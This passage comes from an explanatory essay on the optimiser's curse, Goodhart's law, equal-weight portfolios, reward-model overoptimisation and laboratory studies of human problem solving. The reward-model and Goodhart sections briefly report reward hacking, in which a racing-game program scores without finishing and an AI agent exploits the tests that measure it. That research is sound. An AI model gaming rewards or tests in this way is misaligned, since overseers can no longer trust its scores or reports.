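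Money is sometimes better spent on improving the estimates than on searching more. Four times the budget could pay for estimates of 40 sites instead of ten, or for four times as much data on each of the ten, which would typically halve σ. If σ starts at £100,000, searching 40 sites yields an average true gain of £153,000, compared with £138,000 from better data on ten. If σ starts at £300,000, the 40 sites yield £68,000 and the better data £85,000.

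Smith and Winkler recommend applying the formula to every estimate before choosing. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this removes the disappointment without changing the ranking. Otherwise, it can change the choice. Suppose site A's estimate is £300,000 above average with a σ of £300,000, and site B's is £100,000 above average with a σ of £50,000. If τ is £100,000, A's estimated advantage shrinks to £30,000 and B's to £80,000, so the company should choose B.

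Ben-Haim asks where the company would get μ and τ. The company could estimate them from the figures for all the sites together, since the variance of the estimates minus σ² gives τ². With ten sites, though, this estimate of τ would be very rough. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he and his colleagues published a similar hierarchical Bayesian analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

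Ben-Haim's alternative resembles Simon's satisficing. The company sets a minimum acceptable profit and picks the site that could absorb the largest error, in multiples of its σ, and still reach that minimum. If the minimum is £50,000 above average, A can absorb 0.83σ and B can absorb 1σ, so the company picks B. At £80,000, A can absorb 0.73σ and B only 0.4σ, so it picks A. The method needs no τ, but the choice depends on the minimum. The company could also use one part of its data to choose a site and another to estimate that site's value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several such corrections and finds that cross-fitting, which splits the data in this way, does best when the options are similar.

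### Goodhart's law and very large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one estimate in 1,000 also contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds a random amount between £1 million and £100 million. When any estimate contains a blunder, the company chooses a site with one regardless of the site's merits, so on average it gets an ordinary site. The table gives averages in thousands of pounds above an average site, with τ and σ both set to £100,000.

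| Sites compared | Winner's estimate, normal errors | Winner's true profit, normal errors | Winner's true profit, with rare blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 218 | 109 | 108 |
| 100 | 355 | 177 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 458 | 229 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 545 | 272 | 0 |

The chance that no estimate contains a blunder is 90% with 100 sites but almost zero with 10,000. With 10,000 sites, the company might as well pick one at random.

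This is one form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a case from 2016, a program learned to score highly in a racing video game without completing the course.

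El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error and examine how well the measure and goal correlate among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With a power-law error, whose extreme values are much more common, the correlation can become negative if the error's tail is thicker than the goal's. As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that a measure whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 should not be used to select fewer than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But a correlation near zero among the top scorers does not mean that selecting them did harm, since in one of their examples the goal only stops improving.

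*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the average true value of all options that score above a threshold. A very high score can come from a good option with a moderate error or from an enormous error alone. If errors are independent of true values and have much heavier tails, an enormous error becomes the more likely explanation as the threshold rises, and the average true value falls back to the average for all options. If errors are independent of true values and have very light tails, as normally distributed errors do, the average grows without limit as long as true values have no upper limit.

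Both results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false. For example, the owners of the worst sites may supply the most inflated traffic forecasts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if errors have the thickest tails where the goal is worst, optimising the measure can do unlimited harm. Lighter tails are not always safer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a constructed case where the error depends on the goal, and the goal falls to zero faster as the error's tail gets lighter.

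### Optimised portfolios against equal division

The economist Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to choose investments that offer the best trade-off between average return and risk. His method requires the average return of every asset, its variance and its covariance with every other asset. That is 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Investors have to estimate all of them from past data.

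DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 versions of such optimisation against dividing the money equally among the N assets, a rule known as 1/N. They used seven datasets of monthly returns, in which most assets were themselves portfolios, such as industry groups or national share indices. They estimated each model's inputs from past months, then compared the portfolios' performance in later months on return per unit of risk (the Sharpe ratio), the risk-free return that an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading.

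None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of the three. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), reports that the model with the best Sharpe ratios minimised risk without using average returns and did not allow short selling (betting on a fall in price). Even that model did not beat equal division by a statistically significant margin in any of the seven datasets.

An example in the draft shows how this can happen. Two assets each have a true average return of 8% and volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimal weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91, or 635% and −535% when scaled to add up to 100%. By this calculation, the investor should bet more than five times his wealth against the second asset. The portfolio's true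 return is still 8%, but its volatility is 26%.

Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that optimisation would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat equal division, or 1/N, with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors usually use five or ten years. The estimates apply to the basic model, but in simulations the versions that allow for estimation error needed only moderately less data. The researchers expected optimisation to do better than 1/N when there is plenty of data, there are few assets and the best portfolio is much better than equal division. They stressed that they used 1/N as a benchmark and were not recommending it.

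### Do simple rules win in uncertain worlds?

Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes Gigerenzer on the portfolio study. Gigerenzer, whose simple rule for comparing city sizes did as well as statistical methods, tells investors that they can switch from the 1/N rule to the optimal method in about the year 2500, if the same stocks are still around. More generally, he favors complex methods when the risks are known, but simple rules when the situation is uncertain, with many options and little data.

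Statistical theory supports part of this. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, where variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample of data to the next. Equal division ignores the data, so it has no variance, and its bias is small if no asset is much better than the rest. An optimiser may have little bias but high variance. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) similarly argues that, although in theory extra assets can only help, in practice the errors in estimating them can outweigh the benefit.

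The usual reply is that an optimiser can allow for errors in its estimates. Regularised methods penalise extreme solutions, and Bayesian methods pull estimates towards a reasonable prior estimate, as Smith and Winkler do. In the depot example, the Bayesian correction removes the disappointment completely, but only because τ and σ are known exactly. In the two-asset example, pulling both estimated returns halfway to their average still leaves weights of 343% and −243%. Banning short selling works much better. It puts everything into the first asset, which loses almost nothing because the two assets are nearly identical.

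Later researchers have proposed many rules that they say beat equal division, and Yuan and Zhou list some of them in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Bowei Li tested 13 of these rules on many datasets, because a test on only a few can suffer from selection bias. The optimiser's curse could produce such a bias if researchers try many rules and publish those that happen to do well on a few datasets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that equal division is still hard to beat.

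So regularisation recovers some of the loss, but in share portfolios it has not reliably recovered enough to beat equal division. Gigerenzer's general lesson goes further than this evidence supports, because equal division among diversified groups of shares may already be close to the best portfolio, and it would do badly if one asset were clearly better than the others. The study is also not evidence for human intuition, since a computer can apply the equal-division rule too.

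### Over-optimising a learned score

Companies that build chatbots use proxies on a large scale. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model is trained to predict which answers they prefer. A developer can then generate n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest predicted score, which is the depot problem with answers in place of sites. The developer can also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot until it tends to give high-scoring answers.

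Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully what happens when this search goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

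The gold score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d (α − β d), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the smaller model and its data. The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 20 answers, the best of about 10,000 would on average be no better than a random answer. The researchers chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

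More data and larger reward models gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models barely did better than chance. Gao and colleagues also derive the shrinkage formula used in the depot example. Under that formula, the true score would keep rising with the estimate, but the gold score fell, so ordinary noise cannot be the only cause. They attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the smaller model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

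Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have heavy tails. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to 16,000 chatbot answers looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They proved that light-tailed errors do no harm if they are independent of true quality, so the fall that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that the errors are not independent. A search program can similarly exploit a faulty mathematical checker, and an AI agent can exploit the tests used to measure how long a task it can complete.

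Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, and correcting for answer length did not eliminate it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a developer can search with a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested the reward models on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that each model achieved at any n.

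This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model with no noise in the labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0% for that model, but √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger models. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

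In theory, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ here is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. This bound grows as slowly as the optimiser's curse, and for a similar reason. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't support a choice among more answers than that. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. The theory also implies that n should grow roughly in proportion to M.

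Both experiments with gold models, however, used another reward model as the "truth". Any gap between that model and what people want would add to the effects the researchers measured.

### Do people escape by searching less?

A manager who compares three depot sites risks less disappointment than a program that compares 1,000 with equally accurate estimates, but when errors are normal, the site the program picks is still better on average. Searching less improves the result only when errors are heavy-tailed or depend on the true values, as in the table, where comparing 100 sites gives a better result than comparing 1,000.

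People's estimates may also be much less accurate than a program's. If τ is £100,000 and a manager's errors have a standard deviation of £300,000, the manager overestimates the best-looking of ten sites by an average of £438,000. A program whose errors have a standard deviation of £100,000 compares 1,000 sites and overestimates its winner by an average of only £229,000, and the site it picks is better on average.

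People can bring the curse on themselves without comparing many options. A manager who likes site A can change the traffic forecast, then the rent, until A scores highest. The most favourable of three independent estimates for one site overstates its profit by 0.85σ on average, the same as when he picks the highest estimate among three equally good sites. But a search through different sites can find a better one, which re-estimating A cannot do. Averaging the three estimates instead would reduce the standard error to 0.58σ. We can't determine from theory alone whether people lose more from this wishful selection than they gain by searching less, because that depends on how often they do it and how large their errors are.

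People have some protection against blunders because they know roughly what a depot can earn. A manager who sees a forecast of £60 million will suspect a misplaced decimal point. A program can apply the same check if someone gives it a limit. In the table, discarding every estimate above £1 million would restore nearly all the gain that the blunders removed. But neither the manager nor the program would catch a plausible error, such as a traffic forecast made before a new bypass opened.

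## Laboratory puzzles with a known best answer

A computer can find the shortest tour of 24 cities exactly. Researchers who give people the same map can therefore measure each person's optimality gap without the estimation errors of the depot problem. Other small puzzles allow the same measurement, and people do far better at some than at others.

### Twenty million tours

In 2023, 1,107 people played a route game on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Each layout showed 10 to 24 cities, and the player tapped them to make a short round trip from a marked start. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, collected 20.8 million round trips across 150,000 layouts, an average of 139 per layout, and compared them with the shortest one for each layout.

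| Cities | Average gap | Average gap of the best tour any player found | Average time per tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 3.5 s |
| 12 | 7.2% | 0.0% | 4.3 s |
| 15 | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.3 s |
| 19 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 6.7 s |
| 24 | 11.0% | 0.3% | 8.7 s |

Yan and colleagues put the overall gap at about 10%, though the plain average of the gaps at the five sizes is 8.5%. On the delivery round, with its depot and ten addresses, a typical player would drive a little over 85 km where 80 km is enough, slightly more than the driver's 84 km.

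The number of possible tours grows enormously between 10 and 24 cities, yet the average gap less than doubles. Each extra city also adds less to the gap, from about 0.5 percentage points per city between 10 and 12 cities to 0.24 between 19 and 24. Players took about 0.35 seconds per city at every size, and *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* reports that solution times grow roughly linearly for puzzles of up to 120 points. So as puzzles get larger, people keep a steady pace but their gap grows, whereas an exact program still finds the shortest tour but takes longer. The gaps in the table come from small puzzles, however, and don't show how people would manage the hundreds of stops that a parcel company has to plan.

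The players also had little reason to look for shorter tours. They had two seconds per city and never learned how long their tours were. Prizes depended on how many blocks of 40 puzzles they completed, and a block with even one unfinished puzzle did not count. The averages therefore come from quick attempts, and people who tried harder might have done better.

The best tours are much closer to the optimum but took far more labour. To get within 0.3% of the optimum on a map of 24 cities, someone would have to collect about 139 tours, which takes 20 minutes of human time, and have a computer measure them all. An exact program finds the optimum in ten seconds at most.

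### What a human tour resembles

Yan and colleagues also asked which procedure produces tours like people's. They compared tours on five measures, such as the share of links in common, and combined these into a similarity score from 0 to 1. Two people's tours of the same layout shared 50% of their links on average and scored 0.547. A person's tour and the shortest tour shared 58% and scored 0.592. People's tours therefore resemble the shortest tour more than they resemble each other, presumably because different people go wrong in different places.

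Psychologists had proposed several rules to explain how people choose a route. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the traveller always goes to the closest unvisited city, which often leaves a few distant ones for a long trip at the end. This rule scored only 0.447. Two other rules start from the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the cities, and then insert the inner cities one at a time. They scored about the same as nearest neighbour, but this slightly understates them, because they shared 56 to 57% of their links with human tours and lost points mainly on the order and path of the visits.

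A neural network that had never seen a human tour produced the most human-like tours, scoring 0.600, level with the best network trained directly on people's tours. It first learned to copy the shortest tours of 75,000 layouts, then trained on tours it generated itself, with a reward for shorter ones. For each new layout, it generated 100 tours and kept the shortest. It also reproduced typical human flaws, such as departures from the outline, better than the other methods did.

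Yan and colleagues suggest that people may work similarly, by learning from experience what good tours look like and then considering several before they start. Players did pause longest before choosing their first city, which fits this suggestion, but the evidence is weak. The exact solver, which nobody proposes as a model of the mind, scored almost the same as the network (0.592 against 0.600). Players also probably did not imagine 100 tours in the 3.5 seconds they spent on a ten-city puzzle.

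### Outlines, crossings and further attempts

If every city lies on the outline, the shortest tour follows it, and even a puzzle with 50 cities is easy. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) therefore proposed that difficulty depends on the number of cities inside the outline, not on the total. They tested this with puzzles of 10 and 20 cities. People's tours were shorter than those produced by the nearest-neighbour rule and rarely crossed themselves. The two explanations are hard to separate in the WeChat results, because layouts with more cities usually also have more inside the outline.

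People can see a crossing at a glance, and avoiding crossings is a good habit because the shortest tour on a flat map never crosses itself. If the roads from A to B and from C to D cross at X, going directly from A to C is shorter than going through X, and so is going directly from B to D. The roads AC and BD together are therefore shorter than AB and CD, so replacing the crossing pair shortens the tour. If that swap would split the tour into two loops, linking A to D and B to C works instead.

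Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, let 28 participants make as many attempts as they liked at each of 28 maps, and told them the length of each tour they drew. The participants made 6,441 attempts, about eight per person per map. Their last tours were significantly shorter than their first. When they changed their best tour so far, they tended to keep the links that belonged to the shortest possible tour and replace the others, although nobody had told them which links those were.

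On one map, a participant found the shortest tour in 16 attempts, while simulated annealing needed 1,600 steps in the best of 1,000 runs. This comparison overstates the participant's advantage, because the participant may have imagined and rejected many other tours, and a computer can perform an annealing step in almost no time. Still, it shows that the changes people make between attempts are far from random.

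However, the changes got worse after many attempts at the same map. Participants became less able to tell good links from bad ones, and Acuña and Parada concluded that participants "ran out of ideas". Those who made more attempts still ended with smaller gaps, though further improvements took more and more attempts.

These participants practised for an average of 2.6 hours. None of the experiments in this section tested people who plan routes or pack lorries for a living, so the results apply to beginners. Professionals may do considerably better.

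### Packing a bag

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Like the travelling salesman problem, it is NP-hard.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | £13 | £2.17 |
| B | 5 kg | £10 | £2.00 |
| C | 5 kg | £10 | £2.00 |
| D | 4 kg | £6 | £1.50 |

The greedy method takes items in order of value per kilogram and skips any that no longer fit. It packs A and D, worth £19. The best bag contains B and C and is worth £20. The greedy bag has 95% of the best bag's value but none of its items, and swapping a single item doesn't improve it. The packer must take out both items at once to reach the best bag.

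Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight puzzles of this kind, with two attempts at each. The screen showed every item's weight and value, along with running totals. Participants had four minutes and could earn up to $4 per attempt, depending on how close they came to the best value. They found the best bag in 37.4% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 2.7% on the hardest puzzle to 74.4% on the easiest, and from 6% for the least successful person to 56% for the most successful.

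The participants' bags contained on average 97.4% of the best possible value. This result can't be compared directly with an 11% gap on a tour, because filling the bag at random already gives 85.3%. The participants gained about 82% of the difference between a random bag and the best one. A random tour of ten cities scattered over a square is roughly 80% longer than the shortest, so someone who comes within 6.2% of the shortest has made more than 90% of the possible saving. The WeChat players did this in 3.5 seconds, while the participants packing bags took almost three minutes.

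The packers mostly started with items of high value per kilogram, as the greedy method does, and then looked for improvements. They were reluctant to remove items they had packed early, so the first bag they filled strongly influenced their final one. In the example above, someone who began with A would probably have kept it. Packers who exchanged several items at once did better on the hard puzzles.

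They also didn't know when they had succeeded. Of those who found the best bag on their first attempt, 31.2% failed to find it on their second. A program can establish which bag is best by checking every selection. Ten items allow only 1,024 selections, and the computer that scores a billion tours a second could check them all in about a millionth of a second.

The 20 participants did much better as a group than individually. Each looked at 3.6% of the possible selections on average, but together they looked at 42.1%. On every puzzle at least one of them found the best bag quickly, so choosing the most valuable bag from the whole group would have given the right answer every time.

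### Puzzles that are hard for solvers

If people search in roughly the way some programs do, the same puzzles should be hard for both. Murawski and Bossaerts measured the difficulty of each puzzle by the number of items that a program must choose by trial and error before the greedy method can complete the best bag. In the example this number is one, because once B is in the bag, the greedy method skips A, which no longer fits, and adds C. People's success fell as the number rose, as it had in an earlier experiment in which 124 participants tried the same puzzles.

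People's success was not significantly related to the size of the table that a program would need for a method like the one Held and Karp used for tours. For one ten-item puzzle, that method requires about 109 bits of memory, far more than a person can hold in mind. How hard a puzzle is for a computer therefore depends on the method, and people's difficulties resemble those of methods that start greedily and then make corrections.

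Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, looked for a measure of difficulty that doesn't require knowing the answer. They turned the puzzle into a yes-or-no question of whether any selection of items weighs at most a share c of the total weight and is worth at least a share p of the total value. If c is much larger than p, the answer is almost always yes and a suitable selection is easy to find; if c is much smaller, the answer is almost always no. The probability of a yes drops steeply in a narrow band near c = p, and two solvers that work on different principles both took longest there. With 50 items, the hardest questions had c between 40 and 52% and p between 52 and 68%.

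They also tested whether people slow down in the same band, using data from 22 people who had packed 15 bags from ten items each. A packer must keep judging whether any other selection is worth more than the current one, so the time before the next move roughly measures how hard that judgement is. This time also peaked close to the band.

Yadav and colleagues call this "initial evidence", which seems right, because they measured how long people took and not whether they succeeded. Packers are also likely to have a full bag when they reach the hard band. They can then make progress only by taking something out, which might slow them down however hard the question was for a solver. The success rates better support the link between human and machine difficulty, although they come from only eight puzzles.

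### Why a picture helps with tours

On a map, the positions of the cities determine the length of any tour. The player can see the outline, the clusters and the crossings without calculating distances. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, found that people judged a tour to be a better figure the closer it was to the shortest. People can therefore use their sense of shape to judge roughly how good a tour is.

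The knapsack puzzle was also shown as a picture. Murawski and Bossaerts drew each item as a square whose size showed its weight and whose colour showed its value. But a square's position didn't show which items belonged together, and nobody can see at a glance that two 5 kg items exactly fill a 10 kg bag while a 6 kg item and a 5 kg item are too heavy for it. Comparing values per kilogram requires division, which most people do slowly and inaccurately. People did worse on puzzles where heavier items were also more valuable, which made these ratios hard to tell apart.

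A drawing helps when good solutions look different from bad ones. If a player received only a list of the 45 distances between ten cities, or a list of air fares that don't match the distances on any map, they would have no outline to follow and no crossings to notice. A program that checks all 181,440 tours would take just as long as before. People's good results with tours are evidence of a talent for geometry, but little evidence of how they would handle a budget or a staff rota.

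### Finding a hidden peak

In some searches, each trial carries a penalty and the searcher can't see the options' scores in advance. Borji and Itti (2013), in *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, gave 23 students, none studying mathematics or engineering, a blank screen that hid a curve. Clicking along the horizontal axis revealed the curve's height at that point. The students had to find the highest point in as few clicks as possible and decide when to stop. They gained 10 or 20 points for ending close enough to the peak, lost the same number for missing it, and lost one point per click.

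Over 25 curves, the students found the peak 74% of the time, with an average of 12.8 clicks. The target was 2% of the width of the screen, so 13 random clicks would have hit it about 23% of the time. The hardest curve was a single spike, where nothing nearby shows which way to go. On that curve the students succeeded only 26% of the time with an average of 16.5 clicks, about as often as random clicking would. One would expect this from the no-free-lunch theorem, since the students had no structure to use.

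Borji and Itti ran 24 algorithms on the same curves and concluded that the students beat all of them. This holds if hits and clicks count equally. The algorithm DIRECT, which divides the range into smaller and smaller intervals, found the peak more often than the students when it had 30 or more clicks. The students still win under the game's rules, because DIRECT's 17 extra clicks lose 17 points and even a perfect hit rate would regain at most 10.4. But in a search for a new drug, missing the best compound may be far worse than running a few extra tests, and DIRECT would then be the better choice.

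Of the algorithms, Bayesian optimisation most closely matched the students, both in its results and in where it clicked. In another experiment, 19 other students made their first six or so clicks in regions where a statistical model's predictions of the curve were still uncertain. They then increasingly clicked where the model predicted a high value. They stopped after about nine clicks and found the peak 76% of the time.

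This is the best result for people in any of these experiments, but the task had very few trials and only one quantity to adjust. Borji and Itti leave open whether the result would hold with more of either. An algorithm can keep track of a model in ten dimensions, which no person can picture.

### When people stop exploring

In *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014) used the NK model from evolutionary biology to study search over solutions with many parts. A solution consists of N choices, and each choice's contribution to the score depends on K of the others. Ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 combinations. If K is 0, the searcher can settle each choice separately and find the best combination by testing ten single changes. If K is 9, every change alters all ten contributions, so combinations that differ by one choice have unrelated scores, and there are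 many local optima, which no single change can improve.

Participants tried small changes to what they already had after a success, and gradually tried bigger ones after failures. The complexity of the task affected this behaviour only indirectly, because small changes failed more often on complex tasks and those failures led participants to try bigger ones.

Participants also explored too much, because they stopped looking for small improvements too early. Suppose exactly one of the ten possible single changes would raise the score. Someone who gives up after five failures has a 50% chance of missing it, and if they then jump to a distant combination, they lose the gains from their earlier steps. The knapsack packers explored too little, because they refused to remove items they had chosen early. So people don't consistently explore too much or too little. A computer can follow whichever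 policy suits the landscape, but only if someone knows or can estimate how rugged it is.

### Failing with only two options

If people do badly only because there are too many candidates to consider, they should do well when there are only two. In *Failure of intuition when presented with a choice*, Clarke and Hunt (2015) tested 12 students on each of three tasks with two candidates.

In one of these puzzles, students threw a beanbag into one of two hoops but had to choose where to stand before they knew which hoop would be the target. If the hoops are close together, the best place is halfway between them. If they are so far apart that a throw from the middle succeeds less than half the time, it is better to stand beside one hoop. A throw at that hoop almost always succeeds, and it is the target half the time. A student who hits 20% of throws from the middle can therefore raise this to about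 50% by standing beside either hoop.

Clarke and Hunt had measured each student's accuracy over 144 practice throws, so they knew where each one should switch. The students did not switch, and on average they stood as near the middle when the hoops were far apart as when they were close together.

The other two tasks had the same structure. In the detection task, students chose where to look before a small dot appeared in one of two boxes on a screen. Only one of the 12 came close to the best policy. In the memory task, they saw two numbers and later had to repeat one, without knowing in advance which. With long numbers, it is best to memorise one and ignore the other. Nine of the 12 adjusted somewhat as the numbers grew longer, but not enough. Nobody switched at the right point in any of the three tasks. On average, though, people did better than they would have by always standing in the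 middle, looking at the middle or memorising one number.

In a fourth task, 12 students chose a chair from which to pick up one of two beanbags on a long table, again without knowing which one it would be. All 12 chose correctly at every distance, so the instructions did not cause the errors in the earlier tasks. This task may have been easier because people can see how far their arms reach, whereas the result of a throw is uncertain.

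The students' poor knowledge of their own ability can't easily explain the failures either. A student who overestimated his throwing should still have moved to one side eventually, just too late, and no student behaved like that. Perhaps they didn't notice that they had to choose between two strategies. Some said they had looked for a pattern in the order of the targets, though they knew the order was random. Others may have preferred a difficult throw to leaving the result to chance, and the students weren't paid for accuracy.

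These results suggest that people don't necessarily optimise well when a situation is simple. The same kind of people who come within 11% of the best among 10²² tours can fail to choose the better of two places to stand. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the number of options is clearly not the main factor in how well people do. Whether they can see how good a solution is seems to matter more.

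In the hoop task, participants also have to work out for themselves that giving up on one hoop is a sensible option. Route and knapsack puzzles state the options and the score in full, so they can't show how well people formulate a problem for themselves. Defenders of human judgement often say this is where people have the advantage. Clarke and Hunt found a case where people did it badly, but they argue that people's usual habits may be adequate in complicated situations, where working out the best policy takes more effort and gains less. They did not test this claim.

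### Do people do well for the effort they spend?

A gap of 10% is not necessarily a mistake if closing it would take too long. Psychologists who defend this view, known as resource rationality, propose that people choose the way of thinking that maximises

expected value of the result − λ × time spent thinking,

where λ is the value of a second. This goes further than Simon's satisficing, because it treats the amount of effort as something that people optimise too.

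The WeChat results fit this well. Players earned prizes for completing puzzles, so spending 3.5 seconds on a tour 6% longer than the shortest was probably a better use of their time than spending a minute on a perfect one. But the same gap would be expensive for the company with 500 vans. Since researchers rarely know λ, they can explain almost any gap after the fact by choosing a suitable value.

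To make the theory refutable, researchers have to set the penalty for thinking before the experiment. One way is to hide prizes along several possible routes and make players wait three seconds each time they uncover one. The theory then predicts, before anyone plays, where players will look. They should start with the last stop on each route if only those stops can hold a large prize, and with the first stops if only those can. The theory fails if players keep the same habits when the large prizes move. In practice, players mostly change their search as predicted, though they tend to examine stops in travelling order even when another order would be just as good.

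The knapsack results are less favourable. Murawski and Bossaerts found that the average gain from further search soon fell to zero, yet people spent most of their time searching beyond that point. Over 320 attempts, their hope of improvement was on average mistaken, though it may have been reasonable because they couldn't know whether they had already found the best bag. If pay rose in proportion to value, the best bag was worth only about ten cents more than a typical one.

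The hoop results are even harder to explain in this way. Once a student knows roughly how often a throw from the middle succeeds, they only have to compare that figure with one half. The effort of that comparison can hardly outweigh an increase in success from 20% to 50%. A defender of the explanation can also count the effort of noticing the choice, but would then have to measure it separately. Money did not seem to help. In the detection task that Clarke and Hunt repeated, Morvan and Maloney paid substantial rewards for accuracy and their observers still failed to switch, though there were only four of them. A larger experiment could vary the pay and explain the two strategies to half of the students. If higher pay alone made them switch, effort was the obstacle, whereas if only the explanation did, they had not seen that there was a choice to make.

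## Laboratory simulations of supply chains, stock orders and towns

A routing or packing problem stays the same while someone works on it. But a shopkeeper has to buy stock before knowing how many customers will come, and a mayor may wait years to see the effects of a decision. Researchers have built simulations of such problems, starting with a case that has a single decision and no delay.

### The best order for a newsvendor

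A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, and by evening the unsold ones are worthless. Let p be the price of a paper, c its cost and D the unknown demand. The q-th paper sells only if demand is at least q, so adding it to the order changes expected profit by

p × P(D ≥ q) − c.

This stays positive as long as the chance of selling the paper exceeds c/p. The best order is therefore the quantity at which the chance that demand stays at or below it reaches the critical ratio,

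(p − c) / p.

With a price of 12 and a cost of 3, the ratio is 0.75. If every demand from 1 to 300 is equally likely, the best order is 0.75 × 300 = 225. At a cost of 9 the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

If we treat demand as continuous, an order of q leaves q²/600 papers unsold on average. Expected profit is then 9q − q²/50 at the lower cost and 3q − q²/50 at the higher one. The best orders earn about 1,012 and 112 respectively. Always ordering the average demand of 150 would earn 900 at the lower cost and nothing at the higher one.

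### What people ordered

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, gave these figures to business students at Duke University, who bought and sold imaginary "wodgets" for francs. Each of the 33 students whose data survived made 15 orders at each cost. They knew the price, the cost and the range of demand, and could look up the possible profits from any quantity before each order.

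On average, the students ordered 177 when 225 was best and 134 when 75 was best. Both averages lie between the best order and 150, which researchers call the pull to the centre. Expected profit fell by about 5% for the high-profit product and about 60% for the low-profit one, but the losses were closer in francs, at about 47 and 70 per round. (Schweitzer and Cachon print franc amounts that are only two thirds of what their prices imply, but this hardly affects the percentages.) The best orders would earn more than always ordering 150, and the students gained nearly 60% of that extra profit for the high-profit product and under 40% for the low-profit one.

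Fear of losing money doesn't explain the pattern. In a second experiment, some students faced demand between 901 and 1,200, where even the worst outcome was profitable, and they still ordered too few of the high-profit product and too many of the low-profit one. Schweitzer and Cachon were left with two explanations. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, or they may dislike ending the day having ordered too much or too little. Rudi and Drake list later proposals, including one that people simply make random errors. Such errors would pull the average order towards the centre, since there is more room for error below 225 than above it, but Rudi and Drake note evidence that they don't fully explain the pattern.

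Fifteen rounds of feedback produced no significant improvement. The students repeated their previous order in about 64% of rounds, and when they changed it, they moved towards the latest demand more than twice as often as away from it. Teaching didn't help either. All 44 students in the second experiment had studied the newsvendor problem and its formula in a course the year before, yet those given the original range of demand ordered 187 and 142.

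The basic finding has held up. Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023) tested it again in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, and the University of Texas at Dallas' summary of the project lists it as a full replication. The claim that experience doesn't help is less secure. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a newer paper by a researcher named Deck in which, according to its title, experience "minimizes" the pull to the centre. Fifteen rounds may be too few to show learning, because demand varies so much that a good order often does worse than a bad one on a given day.

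### The beer game

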